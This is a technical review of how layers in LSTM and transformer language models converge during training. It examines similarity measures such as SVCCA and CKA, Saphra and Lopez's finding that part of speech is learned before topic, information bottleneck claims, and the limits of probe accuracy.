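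Neither data size nor spacing explains why $h^1$ falls behind $h^2$ later on. The SVCCA score might, because it gives every direction it retains the same weight, and equal weighting altered the result for Morcos and colleagues' deeper model. But Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA and found that lower layers settled first, so equal weighting cannot be the whole explanation. Recomputing Saphra and Lopez's curves with PWCCA would show how much equal weighting contributes.

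Depth is another possible explanation. A two-layer model allows only one comparison, and its upper layer feeds directly into the output layer, so the exception seen in the very top layers of image networks could also apply to $h^2$. The shallow LSTMs are evidence against this, because their upper layers showed no such exception.

The training schedules also differed. Saphra and Lopez cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its value whenever the loss on held-out text rose. Morcos and colleagues used Merity and colleagues' released code, which instead averages the weights over many updates once progress stalls. A cut in the learning rate applies to both layers, so it would affect them differently only if one had been fluctuating more from batch to batch. If $h^1$ had been fluctuating more, its curve would jump towards that of $h^2$ at each cut.

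No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Checkpoint spacing is the most plausible reason that $h^1$ shows no lead, because the difference in the number of updates is so large. It is not known why $h^2$ is slightly ahead.

### How an upper layer can settle before the one below it

It may seem odd that $h^2$ could settle first at all, since the model computes it from $h^1$. At each word the second layer multiplies $h^1$ by four weight matrices, one for each gate and one for the candidate content. Let $W$ be these four matrices stacked on top of each other. If training changes the first layer's output for a word by $\delta$, the input to the second layer changes by

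$$W(h^1 + \delta) - W h^1 = W\delta.$$

When $W\delta$ is close to zero, $h^2$ hardly changes. If the two layers have the same width, $W$ has four times as many rows as columns, so it will rarely cancel any direction completely, but it can still shrink some directions to almost nothing. A gate that is almost fully open or closed reduces the effect on $h^2$ further, because it responds very little to a small change in its input.

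Suppose $h^1$ has three uncorrelated units, $p$, $q$ and $e$, with equal variance. The second layer uses $p$ and $q$ with a weight of 1 and $e$ with a weight of 0.01. Between some checkpoint and the end of training, $e$ is replaced by an unrelated signal $f$, and nothing else changes. The similarity of $h^1$ to its final state is then 0.67 under mean CCA, SVCCA and linear CKA, and at most 0.74 under PWCCA, while the similarity of $h^2$ stays close to 1. Weighting by variance does not discount the change in $h^1$, because $e$ has as much variance as $p$ and $q$ even though the next layer uses it much less.

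A matching change in the second layer's $W$ can also undo an invertible change in $h^1$. The change in $h^1$ can affect linear CKA but not CCA, so the lower layer might seem to lag only when measured with linear CKA.

The usual order does not require such special conditions. At a given checkpoint, $h^1$ does not depend on the second layer's weights, so it can stay fixed while $h^2$ keeps changing. Bottom-up convergence is therefore unsurprising, though not inevitable. To study the exception, one could measure the similarity of $Wh^1$ instead of $h^1$, using the final $W$ throughout. If the lag disappeared, the late changes in $h^1$ would lie mostly in directions that the second layer barely uses.

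### Directions that settle and directions that keep moving

The late-moving directions that led Morcos and colleagues to propose PWCCA appeared in their LSTMs on both corpora. They then asked whether directions that settle early stay settled. The procedure was as follows:

1. Apply CCA to a layer at an early checkpoint and the same layer halfway through training.
2. Take the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest.
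3. Compare each group with the layer at all the other checkpoints after the early one.

The first group remained highly correlated with the layer throughout training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with it. Morcos and colleagues concluded that by the halfway point the model had learned what its task required, and that the unstable directions were probably noise.

Part of this result follows from how the groups were chosen, since the 100 best-matched directions were selected because they matched halfway through training. They continued to match through the second half, which the selection did not guarantee, and this is good evidence that a stable core exists.

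The evidence that the other directions are noise is weaker. It is that they were still changing after performance had levelled off. Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so a direction that improved predictions for a few rare words would hardly affect it. A more direct test would be to remove the unstable directions from a trained LSTM and measure how much worse it predicts each word.

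The split also affects the order in which layers appear to settle. An unweighted score averages over stable and unstable directions, so a layer with many unstable ones will appear to settle later even if its stable directions formed early. This could have happened to $h^1$ in Saphra and Lopez's model, but the published curves give only the average.

### Why every curve ends at 1

At the last checkpoint, the score compares a layer with itself, so the curve always reaches 1, even if training made the model worse.

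Random movement alone can produce a smoothly rising curve. Imagine a layer whose many weights start at zero and take random, independent steps of equal size. After $t$ steps, the typical squared length of the weight vector is proportional to $t$. The rest of the run adds steps unrelated to those already taken, so the cosine of the angle between the weights at step $t$ and at step $T$ is about

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{t/T}.$$

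Halfway through, this "similarity to the final state" is 0.71. If the learning rate then falls to a quarter of its previous value, each later step adds only a sixteenth as much squared length, and the halfway similarity rises to $\sqrt{1/(1 + 1/16)} = 0.97$. The layer appears to have settled, but it has learned nothing and is only moving more slowly.

This example uses weights and the published curves use activations, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. In both cases, though, a high score in the middle of a run is weak evidence of learning if the learning rate falls later. Differences between layers are more informative, because the layers of one model usually share a learning rate schedule.

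Even those differences have more than one possible cause. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations that researchers have offered for bottom-up convergence. The loss may vary more smoothly with the weights of the lower layers, which would let them converge faster. Lower layers may also receive vanishing gradients as the loss falls, or may stay close to their initial weights while higher layers change more. Only the first explanation implies that lower layers learn faster, because a layer that barely changes is near its final state throughout training.

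Scores from before training help to separate these cases. One could plot the share of the distance covered,

$$\frac{s_\ell(t) - s_\ell(0)}{1 - s_\ell(0)},$$

instead of $s_\ell(t)$. A layer that starts at 0.8 and has reached 0.9 is then level with one that starts at 0.2 and has reached 0.6, although the raw curves make the first look far ahead. Saphra and Lopez's curves start after the first epoch, so they do not provide the $s_\ell(0)$ that this correction needs.

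Freezing a layer that looks settled tests whether it has finished learning. *AutoFreeze* (2021) applied SVCCA five times per epoch while a language model learned to classify film reviews, and treated a score above 0.9 as the ideal signal to freeze a layer. But the score requires the final model, so it can't be used to decide when to freeze layers during training. *SmartFRZ* (2024) avoided this problem in an experiment by using an already trained model as the reference. Freezing each layer once its CKA curve had levelled off gave 81.75% accuracy with 52% of the computation of full training, which gave 81.68%. In a second comparison, freezing gave 74.89% accuracy with 56% of the computation, against 74.95% for full training. In these networks, layers that looked settled needed little or no further training.

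The same study contains another exception to bottom-up order. Layers 10 and 20 generally settled before layers 40 and 50, but layer 30 settled before layers 10 and 20. The study's freezing method therefore selects layers individually instead of working upwards from the input.

### The same measurement on transformers

Researchers have since repeated the measurement on transformers, mostly with Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each word separately. Each part adds its output to a running vector for the word. Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded these additions for one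 batch of text and used linear CKA to compare them with those at the last checkpoint.

Earlier layers settled faster than later ones in models of every size. Larger models also settled faster overall, because more of their later layers settled early. After 20% of training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for the MLP parts and 0.7 for the attention parts, while in the two smallest models it was around 0.5.

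The Pythia models processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, and their layers still settled from the bottom up. A large training set therefore does not by itself remove the lower layers' lead, at least in transformers. The Pythia checkpoints also covered the start of training closely, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. These results again suggest that the LSTM was an exception because of its checkpoint spacing or something specific to that model.

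The absolute scores are harder to interpret because Pythia's learning rate rose briefly and then fell along a cosine curve for the rest of training. In the random-walk example, a schedule of this shape would give a similarity of about 0.7 after 20% of training, compared with 0.45 at a constant rate. So a score of 0.7 or 0.8 at that point does not show that a layer had nearly finished learning. Peak learning rates also differed between models, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00016 for the largest, which may account for some of the difference between model sizes.

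Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers whose weights used more of their available dimensions tended to settle earlier, particularly in the attention parts. They note that this relationship is purely correlational and that they tested only one model family and one dataset.

Other measures give similar results for the early layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured how much each layer compresses a prompt, and how smoothly its representation changes from one token to the next, at successive Pythia checkpoints. The earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, and the middle layers changed most. One proposed reason is that the early layers mainly turn tokens into a basic representation of words, which needs little revision once learned. These measures describe a layer at a single checkpoint without comparing it with the final checkpoint, so they are not guaranteed to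 reach a fixed value at the end of training.

The timing of learning appears fairly reproducible across training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty runs of the smaller Pythia models, including runs that differed only in their random seed. Task performance and the amount of linguistic information in the representations began to change around step 1,000 and were close to their final levels around step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training. Yet Diehl Martinez and colleagues found CKA scores of only about 0.5 in small Pythia models after 20% of training. Their layers evidently kept changing long after most of the measured linguistic information was in place, so when a layer settles is a poor guide to when it learns grammar.

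Architecture can also matter. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compared OLMo, a conventional transformer, with OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The study estimated how important each layer's feed-forward part was to the model's output at steps 10,000 and 600,000, then correlated the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.97 for OLMoE but only 0.54 for OLMo, so the relative importance of the layers settled earlier in OLMoE. This does not measure the similarity of the layers' activations.

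The strongest recent claim of early settling comes from a much smaller model. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers with six layers of width 128 on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. The models received only arbitrary city numbers and the answers, not the coordinates. Park reports that the city representations were essentially fixed after about 15% of training, while loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

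Park based this finding on visual inspection rather than a similarity score. The plots show the main directions of variation at six checkpoints for each of three tasks, and the third checkpoint is at 15%. By then each task had its characteristic shape: threads for distance, a sheet for angles and separate clusters for compass directions. The falling learning rate probably doesn't explain this, since it was still at about 85% of its peak. But the plots cover only a few dimensions of one layer's 256-dimensional representation of each city, so they can't show which layers settle first.

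Park's result is almost the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found in LSTMs, where many directions kept changing after performance levelled off. The two results are compatible because Park's plots show only the directions with the most variance, while the sorted canonical correlations weight every direction equally. The broad layout of a representation could form early while its minor directions continue to change. Accuracy in Park's models kept rising after the layout had formed, so the improvement must have come from something the plots leave out, such as the minor directions, the other layers or the output weights. Some of the late change that looks like noise in an LSTM could also be useful.

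## Comparing the language model with separately trained taggers: part of speech early, topic late

Saphra and Lopez compared checkpoints of their language model with separately trained taggers to find out when the model learned each linguistic category. Their main finding is that it learns part of speech earlier than topic. The paper first circulated in November 2018, and they changed some of its numbers and explanations before it appeared at a conference in June 2019.

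### The language model and the taggers

The language model's embedding layer and its two recurrent layers had 200 units each. With a vocabulary of 20,000 word types, the model had fewer than 9 million weights. To keep the vocabulary small, Saphra and Lopez left out every sentence containing a word that occurs fewer than 100 times in Wikipedia. This probably made topic harder to learn, because rare words are often the names and technical terms that identify an article.

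Each tagger had a single LSTM layer. Each tag set had a next-tag predictor, an input tagger for the current word, and a control with shuffled labels. The table gives each tagger's accuracy on test text from the same source as its training text. GMB is the Groningen Meaning Bank, a collection of annotated English texts.

| Tag set | Classes | Text and labels | Training words | Next tag | Current tag | Shuffled labels |
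|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | Wikipedia, automatic | 665,000 | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | GMB, human | 943,000 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic tag, coarse | 14 | GMB, automatic | 937,000 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic tag, fine | 67 | GMB, automatic | 937,000 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia, article identity | 665,000 | 36% | 37% | 5% |

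At each of the 50 checkpoints, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model's embedding layer with the tagger's, and each of the language model's recurrent layers with the tagger's single recurrent layer. They used the same 191,000 words, from the 100 longest Wikipedia articles, for every comparison. SVCCA needs activations but no labels, so they could also use this text for the taggers trained on the GMB.

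The main experiment used the next-tag predictors because Saphra and Lopez expected the language model's hidden state to encode a prediction of the next word's category rather than the current word's category. Predicting the next tag instead of the current one lowers part-of-speech accuracy from over 90% to about 50% but makes almost no difference to topic accuracy.

The choice also favours part of speech over topic in a way that has little to do with how much context each needs. A language model's word probabilities already imply a probability for each tag $k$:

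$$p(k \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{context})\; p(k \mid w, \text{context})$$

If every word had only one possible tag, the second factor would always be 0 or 1, and the forecast for each tag would be the sum of the model's probabilities for the words with that tag. Many words have only one common tag, so a model that gets better at predicting words will usually also get better at predicting tags. The identity of the article can't be calculated with a similar sum.

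### A practical ceiling and a baseline

Two networks rarely reach an SVCCA score of 1, even when they do the same job. To find a realistic maximum, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model on the same data from different random starting weights. As training progressed, the first model's similarity to the finished second model rose to only about 0.64. Saphra and Lopez did not expect any tagger to score higher.

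This is a useful reference point but not a strict limit. Two language models each have many directions of their own, which lower the average correlation between them. A tagger that separates only 17 classes might use a few strong directions, and if the language model had all of them, the score could be close to 1.

Different layers of the same language model were less alike than the same layer in the two separately trained models, and neighbouring layers were more alike than distant ones. This supports comparing embedding layers with embedding layers and recurrent layers with recurrent layers, but it does not show which of the language model's two recurrent layers should resemble the tagger's single one. Saphra acknowledges in her thesis that there is no theoretical reason to expect high scores between modules with similar roles, though they often occur in practice.

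Saphra and Lopez used control taggers as a lower baseline. They assigned the controls' labels at random, in proportion to how often each true tag occurs, so these taggers could not learn any relationship between words and tags. Their similarity to the language model was still well above zero. Saphra takes this to mean that LSTMs retain much of the structure of their input regardless of what they are trained to output.

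Word frequency alone can produce a large part of this similarity, especially in the embedding layer. Every occurrence of "the" has the same embedding, so the 191,000 rows of the matrix are far from independent. Suppose two embedding layers of $d$ units contain unrelated random numbers. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and consider a signal that is 1 wherever that word occurs and 0 elsewhere. The share $g_i$ of this signal that one layer can reproduce, and the resulting mean squared canonical correlation, are approximately

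$$g_i = \frac{\lambda p_i}{1+\lambda p_i}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \rho_i^2 \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the shares $g_i$ add up to $d$. For a very common word, $g_i$ is close to 1 in both layers, so they have that signal in common even though their numbers are unrelated.

Suppose word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With 20,000 words and 200 units, the mean squared correlation is then about 0.15 (a typical correlation of 0.39), compared with 0.03 if all the rows were independent. The SVCCA score would differ because of truncation and because it averages the correlations without squaring them, but it would still be far above zero. The recurrent layers also represent the current word, so they share some of this effect. A shuffled-label baseline includes the effect,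 so it is a much better reference point than zero.

### Recurrent layers

In both recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity for both sets of semantic tags was consistently lower than for coarse part of speech. In $h^2$, the layer that feeds the output, similarity levelled off first for part of speech and later for the semantic tags, and was still rising for topic at the end of training.

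In the first version of the paper, Saphra and Lopez call a representation stable when its score varies little over several epochs and stays at or below its peak. They say it has converged only if the score also stays close to its maximum. A score can therefore stabilise at a low level, or below an earlier peak, so early stability does not mean that the model has learned everything it could about a category.

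For $h^1$, by contrast, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then rose. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the layer begins with simple properties that are useful for any task on the same text, loses some of them, and later develops structure that it shares with each tagger. The initial fall across all taggers is evidence against a purely grammatical explanation, because similarity to the topic tagger should not have followed the same pattern if the layer were only gaining or losing part-of-speech information.

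The topic result is the hardest to interpret, because the language model was consistently less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one with shuffled topics. In the paper's first version, Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model was actively decorrelating its representation from long-range context early in training, perhaps because this made short-range dependencies easier to learn. The revised version suggests only that the model did not yet capture enough context to identify a topic.

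The weaker explanation is more plausible, but the language model may still represent topic even when the topic tagger scores below the shuffled-topic baseline. Suppose SVCCA averages over 50 directions, and the topic tagger uses 40 of them for topic and 10 for recent words. If the language model matches all 10 word directions and 10 of the topic directions, and has nothing in common with the other 30, the score is 0.4. A tagger trained on shuffled topics has no topic to learn, so all 50 of its directions might represent recent words. If the language model matches 30 of these, the baseline score is 0.6, which is higher than the real topic tagger's score.

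The low score does suggest that the topic tagger organises its hidden states very differently from the language model. This is unsurprising, because a topic tagger can discard the exact words as long as it keeps a running summary of their subject, while a language model needs the last few words in detail. Training also limited how well the language model could learn to keep such a summary. It used sequences of at most 35 words, so an error in predicting one word could not directly adjust how the model processed words further back than that.

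The steady rise in similarity to the topic tagger is better evidence than its low level, because the tagger is fixed and the rise must come from changes in the language model. Saphra and Lopez connect the rise with a separate finding that LSTMs remember content words, such as nouns, for longer than function words, such as articles. If the model gets better at remembering content words throughout training, its states should become more like those of a topic tagger. They did not measure this memory at their own checkpoints.

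### The embedding layer

The embedding layer's similarity to the taggers started high and declined. The embeddings became more specialised during training but remained much less task-specific than the recurrent layers. Saphra and Lopez propose that some easily learned properties of words help with any language task, and that training gradually replaces them with properties more useful for predicting words. They compare this to the common practice of starting a new network with embeddings from an unrelated task.

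This is a reasonable explanation of the decline, but the high starting level is weaker evidence for it. The calculation above shows that two embedding layers can be substantially similar because of common words alone, before either has learned anything. The gap between the real taggers and the shuffled controls would better measure shared linguistic properties.

Tied weights may also have contributed to the decline. In a model with tied weights, the same table of word vectors serves as both the embedding layer and the output layer. The vector for "house" must then represent the word when the model reads it and also make it probable in contexts where it comes next. A tagger's embeddings only have to represent the words it reads, because its output layer predicts tags. *Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), a related workshop paper, used a model with tied weights, but the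 later paper doesn't mention them. If the later paper's model also had them, the vectors' second use could have made its embeddings less similar to the taggers', and a model with separate tables might show a smaller decline.

### Tagging the current word instead

When Saphra and Lopez replaced the next-tag predictors with input taggers, the curves kept similar shapes but their ranking changed. Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply in every layer, while similarity to the taggers trained on the GMB often rose slightly. Fine part of speech now had the highest similarity in the recurrent layers. The finding that coarse part of speech scores highest therefore depends on predicting the next tag.

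Saphra interprets this to mean that the model retains detailed information about the words it has read but does not organise its predictions by the same fine categories. A parenthetical example in her thesis reverses the two tag sets, describing the coarse tagger as the more similar one. The paper's results show that the fine tagger was more similar, and the rest of her sentence implies the same.

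The number of classes could explain part of the change. The fine part-of-speech tagger must distinguish singular from plural nouns, as a language model must, while the coarse one does not have to. But the fine semantic tagger has 67 classes and did not score highest, so having more classes does not by itself make a tagger more like a language model.

The input taggers also show that a more accurate tagger isn't necessarily more similar to the language model. The coarse part-of-speech tagger for current words was 93% accurate, compared with 50% for the next-word tagger, yet the language model resembled the current-word tagger much less. A tagger that specialises in an easy task may discard information that a language model needs.

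### The peak and dip in the 2018 curves

The contrast between part of speech and topic looks sharper in the workshop paper. Saphra and Lopez compared the recurrent layers of a two-layer LSTM with two taggers and divided each curve by its maximum, so both peaked at 1. The part-of-speech curve was close to its peak at the first checkpoint and rose until the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell slightly and levelled off, while the topic curve kept rising.

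The paper concludes that a model does well early in training by representing syntax, but later gains more from refining its representation of topic. It supports this with a separate measurement of how concentrated the gradients are for different kinds of words.

Rescaling makes the timing of each curve easier to see, but hides how much similarity there is and how much it changes. A category whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.31 gets a curve from 0.97 to 1, while one whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gets a curve from 0.33 to 1. The first category would seem almost fully learned at the start, but the plot would not show whether its similarity was large or barely above that of a shuffled control. The curves in the later paper are not rescaled and are shown with the controls, so they are better for judging the size of the effect.

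The dip is also weak evidence that the model loses grammatical information, because it is small and follows a change in the learning rate. The first version of the longer paper describes the same dip in $h^2$, but the revised version does not mention it. SVCCA could also produce a dip without any loss of information if growing activity elsewhere in the layer pushed a weak part-of-speech direction below the truncation threshold.

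### Does the model learn part of speech first?

Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger had mostly levelled off when similarity to the topic tagger still had further to rise. This result is narrower than the workshop paper's title implies, because the first checkpoint comes after a full epoch. Similarity to the part-of-speech tagger was already high by then, so most of its rise happened before the curves begin, and similarity to the topic tagger may also have risen quickly during that epoch. The curves therefore cannot show which category, if either, began to develop first, or by how much.

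The loss dropped suddenly at each cut in the learning rate, and similarity scores may have changed abruptly too, so it is hard to tell whether later changes reflect a natural phase of learning or the learning rate schedule. However, a cut affects the scores for all the taggers at once, so it cannot easily explain why the topic score keeps rising while the part-of-speech score does not. Repeating the experiment with a constant or smoothly falling learning rate would show whether the bends in the similarity curves remain.

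Differences between the tag sets matter more for some comparisons than for others:

- **Coarse part of speech and topic.** These taggers learned from the same 665,000 words of Wikipedia, so neither the style of the text nor the amount of it can explain the difference between them. They do differ in number of classes and accuracy.
- **Coarse part of speech and semantic tags.** This comparison is less reliable, because the semantic taggers learned from the GMB and then had to process Wikipedia. The Wikipedia taggers also learned from text that the language model had seen in training, which Saphra and Lopez note could increase their similarity to it.
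- **Fine part of speech and semantic tags.** All three of these taggers learned from similar amounts of GMB text. They offer the fairest comparison between grammar and meaning, although only the part-of-speech labels came from human annotators.

To check the effect of the change in text, Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on GMB test text for the taggers trained on the GMB. Most scores rose, but the curves kept their shapes and the increases were too small to change the conclusions. The gap between coarse part of speech and the semantic tags in the main experiment is therefore partly due to the difference in text. The Wikipedia taggers still have the advantage of sharing training text with the language model.

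That advantage is unlikely to come from verbatim memorisation. The taggers' training text makes up only about 0.3% of the language model's training text, and a model with fewer than 9 million weights could not store much of the 227 million words it was trained on. A shared style and vocabulary are more likely causes, but the part-of-speech and topic taggers share them equally, so they do not explain why those two taggers differ.

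Topic's lower accuracy might suggest that its tagger simply learned less, but the perplexities that Saphra and Lopez report point the other way. The perplexity with shuffled labels is roughly what a tagger can achieve from the class frequencies alone. The logarithm of its ratio to the perplexity with real labels therefore gives the number of bits that the tagger gained by reading the text:

$$\text{bits gained} \approx \log_2 \frac{\text{perplexity with shuffled labels}}{\text{perplexity with real labels}}$$

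For the next tag, this gives $\log_2(8.9/4.3)$, or about 1.0 bit, for coarse part of speech, and $\log_2(81.5/19.1)$, or about 2.1 bits, for topic. The topic tagger is less accurate because it must choose among 100 articles, but it learned more about its labels than the coarse part-of-speech tagger. The fine part-of-speech and fine semantic taggers each gained about 1.9 bits, and the coarse semantic tagger gained 1.4. Poor training of the tagger is therefore not a good explanation for topic's low similarity.

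The coarse part-of-speech tagger gained the least information from the text, so its hidden states may have stayed closest to those of a network that merely keeps track of its input. This could raise its similarity to any other LSTM that reads the same words. But among the input taggers, the fine part-of-speech tagger gained the most information, about 3.9 bits, and also had the highest similarity, so learning more about a tag set does not always make a tagger less like the language model. Subtracting each tag set's own shuffled-label score would more directly separate what the networks share because of the tags from what they share because of the input.

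In the first version of the paper, Saphra and Lopez listed next-tag accuracies of only 21% and 16% for the coarse and fine semantic taggers, about the same as the later figures for shuffled labels. The revised accuracies are 55% and 50%. Both versions report that the semantic tags scored below coarse part of speech. If the taggers themselves improved between versions, this order does not depend on weak semantic taggers. But if the early figures were correct, the first version's curves for semantic tags could not have shown much about meaning, even though they seemed to support the same conclusion.

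The contrast between part of speech and topic holds up better against these objections than the position of the semantic tags does, but it comes from a single language model tracked through training. Differences between the tasks could explain the gap between the two scores' final levels, but the difference in timing is harder to explain this way. Even if the model does learn part of speech first, these results would not show that it builds topic on top of grammar. Saphra and Lopez mention another possibility, gradient starvation, in which easily learned features slow the learning of others.

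### The information bottleneck interpretation

Saphra and Lopez suggest that the early fall in similarity in $h^1$ could reflect two phases of learning described by information bottleneck theory. The theory, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues applied to neural networks, concerns how much information a layer $T$ carries about the input $X$ and the correct output $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the input from knowing the layer's state. An ideal layer would minimise

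$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much information about the output is worth keeping relative to the cost of storing information about the input. According to the theory, a network first increases both kinds of information, and then compresses its representation by discarding information about the input that doesn't help it predict the output.

The language model and the taggers read the same words, so if the language model first learns to represent its input in full, it should resemble the taggers. The similarity should then fall once the language model discards what it does not need for predicting words. The first version of the paper applies the same argument to the embedding layer. Both versions wrongly describe the second phase, when the model discards information about its input, as a reduction in information about the output. Saphra describes it correctly in her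 thesis.

The curves are not good evidence for this explanation. An embedding layer gives each word its own vector, which identifies the word as long as no two words share the same vector. The vector's mutual information with the current word then stays constant throughout training, equal to the word's entropy. The fall in similarity in the embedding layer therefore cannot come from a loss of mutual information with the current word.

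SVCCA also does not measure mutual information in the recurrent layers. Two layers can both preserve everything about the input but have low similarity because they combine the information in different nonlinear ways. The later rise in $h^1$ similarity needs a separate explanation, because compression for different tasks would by itself make the networks less alike. Any initial phase of taking in information could have ended during the first epoch, before the first checkpoint.

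The information bottleneck theory has been in dispute since before the LSTM paper appeared. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result in a small network with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They followed the original method of dividing each unit's range into 30 bins to obtain finite values for mutual information. The estimated information about the input rose and then fell in this network, but it only rose in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit.

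A single unit that computes $\tanh(wx)$ from a normally distributed input $x$ shows why. As the weight $w$ grows from a small value, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimated information increases. When $w$ becomes very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the estimate drops to about 1 bit. The exact output still determines $x$, so the loss comes from the binning.

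Saxe and colleagues also found that networks could perform well on new data without compression, and that compression did not depend on the randomness of the usual training method. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, networks did reduce their information about those inputs, but while learning the relevant ones, not in a separate later phase.

This criticism applies to LSTMs because the entries of an LSTM's hidden state also lie between −1 and 1, so a binned estimate could show compression simply because the weights had grown. Geiger (2020) reviewed such studies in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and concluded that the compression they report is often geometric, meaning that the hidden states cluster more tightly but don't necessarily lose information. SVCCA also measures geometry, so a change in geometry is a more plausible link between the two kinds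 of result than a loss of information.

Later studies have not settled the question. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites one study that found compression with ReLU units when the task included irrelevant information, and another that found both phases in a larger image network. It also notes that the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information.

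*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for two phases in language models. It studied OLMo2, a family of transformers with public checkpoints. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the following text first increased. Information about the input then decreased, starting around when the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through only the first phase. It oscillated for much of training and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

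Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to compress a given kind of data well. Saphra and Lopez's LSTM was more than a hundred times smaller than the model that failed to compress, but its training corpus was also much simpler. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these tend to inhibit compression. The LSTM had no such connections, so evidence from transformers cannot show whether it should have compressed its input.

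The estimates for OLMo2 also depend partly on geometry, because the method scales every hidden state to the same length and measures how widely the states spread over a set of random directions. Conklin and colleagues present the results as useful for comparing models on the same text, not as the true amount of information in a layer. Applying the same estimator to the LSTM's checkpoints could show whether its states contract while its similarity to the taggers falls. Without that measurement, a simpler explanation for the falling curves is that networks reading the same text begin with much in common and become less alike as each adapts to its own task.

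## Similarity scores against probe accuracy on the same checkpoints

Before relying on taggers, Saphra and Lopez used the standard method of training probes to read tags from the language model's hidden states at the same 50 checkpoints. Probe accuracy hardly changed as the language model trained, so they concluded that probes are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and used only SVCCA for the rest of the paper.

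Their probe copied one that Belinkov and colleagues had used on translation models in 2017. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units followed by a softmax:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h_t)\big)$$

One set of probes labelled the current word, as Belinkov and colleagues had done, and another labelled the next word, to match the main tagger experiment. Probe accuracy stayed nearly flat in both sets, while over the same epochs the language model's loss fell and its layers moved towards their final states.

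The case against probes looks strong. The language model became better at predicting words, and its hidden states changed as it did so. Probe accuracy was almost the same at the first and last checkpoints, so it cannot show when these changes happened. A probe might also reach high accuracy by memorising which tag usually goes with each word, and its accuracy would then stay flat whatever the language model learned. In the thesis version of the paper, Saphra interprets the flat curves as a sign of such memorisation. Saphra and Lopez recommend that future studies of linguistic structure compare models with separately trained taggers instead of probing them.

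Computing time was another reason to use SVCCA instead of probes. Each layer needs a new probe at every checkpoint, so three layers and 50 checkpoints require 150 probes per tag set, while SVCCA needs only one tagger per tag set. Probing also requires running the language model over the probe's training text, which brings the total for the Wikipedia tags to about 950,000 words, compared with 191,000 test words for SVCCA. The SVCCA experiments took hours, while the probes took days. Researchers can reduce this gap by storing the hidden states once per checkpoint and reusing them, since those of a 200-unit layer for 665,000 words fill only about half a gigabyte.

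### Why accuracy can stay level while a model improves

A good probe would produce a flat curve if the model had already learned part of speech by the end of the first epoch. Later studies of transformers make this likely. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, throughout its training. Part-of-speech scores passed 90% of their final value within about 10,000 weight updates. Probe scores for the next-word models in *PolyPythias* levelled off at a similar point. Saphra and Lopez's first checkpoint came after about 162,000 updates. Their batches were much smaller, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

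The falling loss does not contradict this. If every word had only one possible tag, the probability of the next word $w$ would be the probability of its tag $k$ times the probability of the word given that tag:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = p(k \mid \text{context})\; p(w \mid k, \text{context})$$

Perplexities multiply in the same way. Saphra and Lopez's next-tag predictor for coarse part of speech had a perplexity of 4.3. A language model that predicted tags equally well and had an overall perplexity of 86 would in effect be choosing among 20 words once the tag was known. If further training improved only the choice of word within each tag, cutting the 20 to 15, overall perplexity would fall to about 65 but next-tag accuracy would stay the same.

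The movement of the layers also does not show that the probes missed something. Similarity to the final state responds to any change in a layer, while a measure of part of speech should not change if only other things do. To show that probes are insensitive, Saphra and Lopez would have needed a case in which the encoding of part of speech had definitely changed but probe accuracy had not, and their experiment does not include one.

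Overall accuracy can still hide some learning. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues scored each part of speech separately, the scores for most classes stopped improving after 10,000 updates, but the score for nouns kept rising. They suggest that a model masters small closed classes such as determiners early, but keeps learning about open-ended classes as it trains on more examples.

### One property against many directions

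Probe accuracy and SVCCA can also diverge at a single checkpoint. Suppose a part-of-speech tagger's layer retains 20 directions after truncation and the language model's layer retains more. If the language model's layer matches 16 of the tagger's directions perfectly and the other four not at all, the score is 16/20, or 0.8. If the tagger's layer instead retains 100 directions and the language model's layer matches only the same 16, the score is 0.16.

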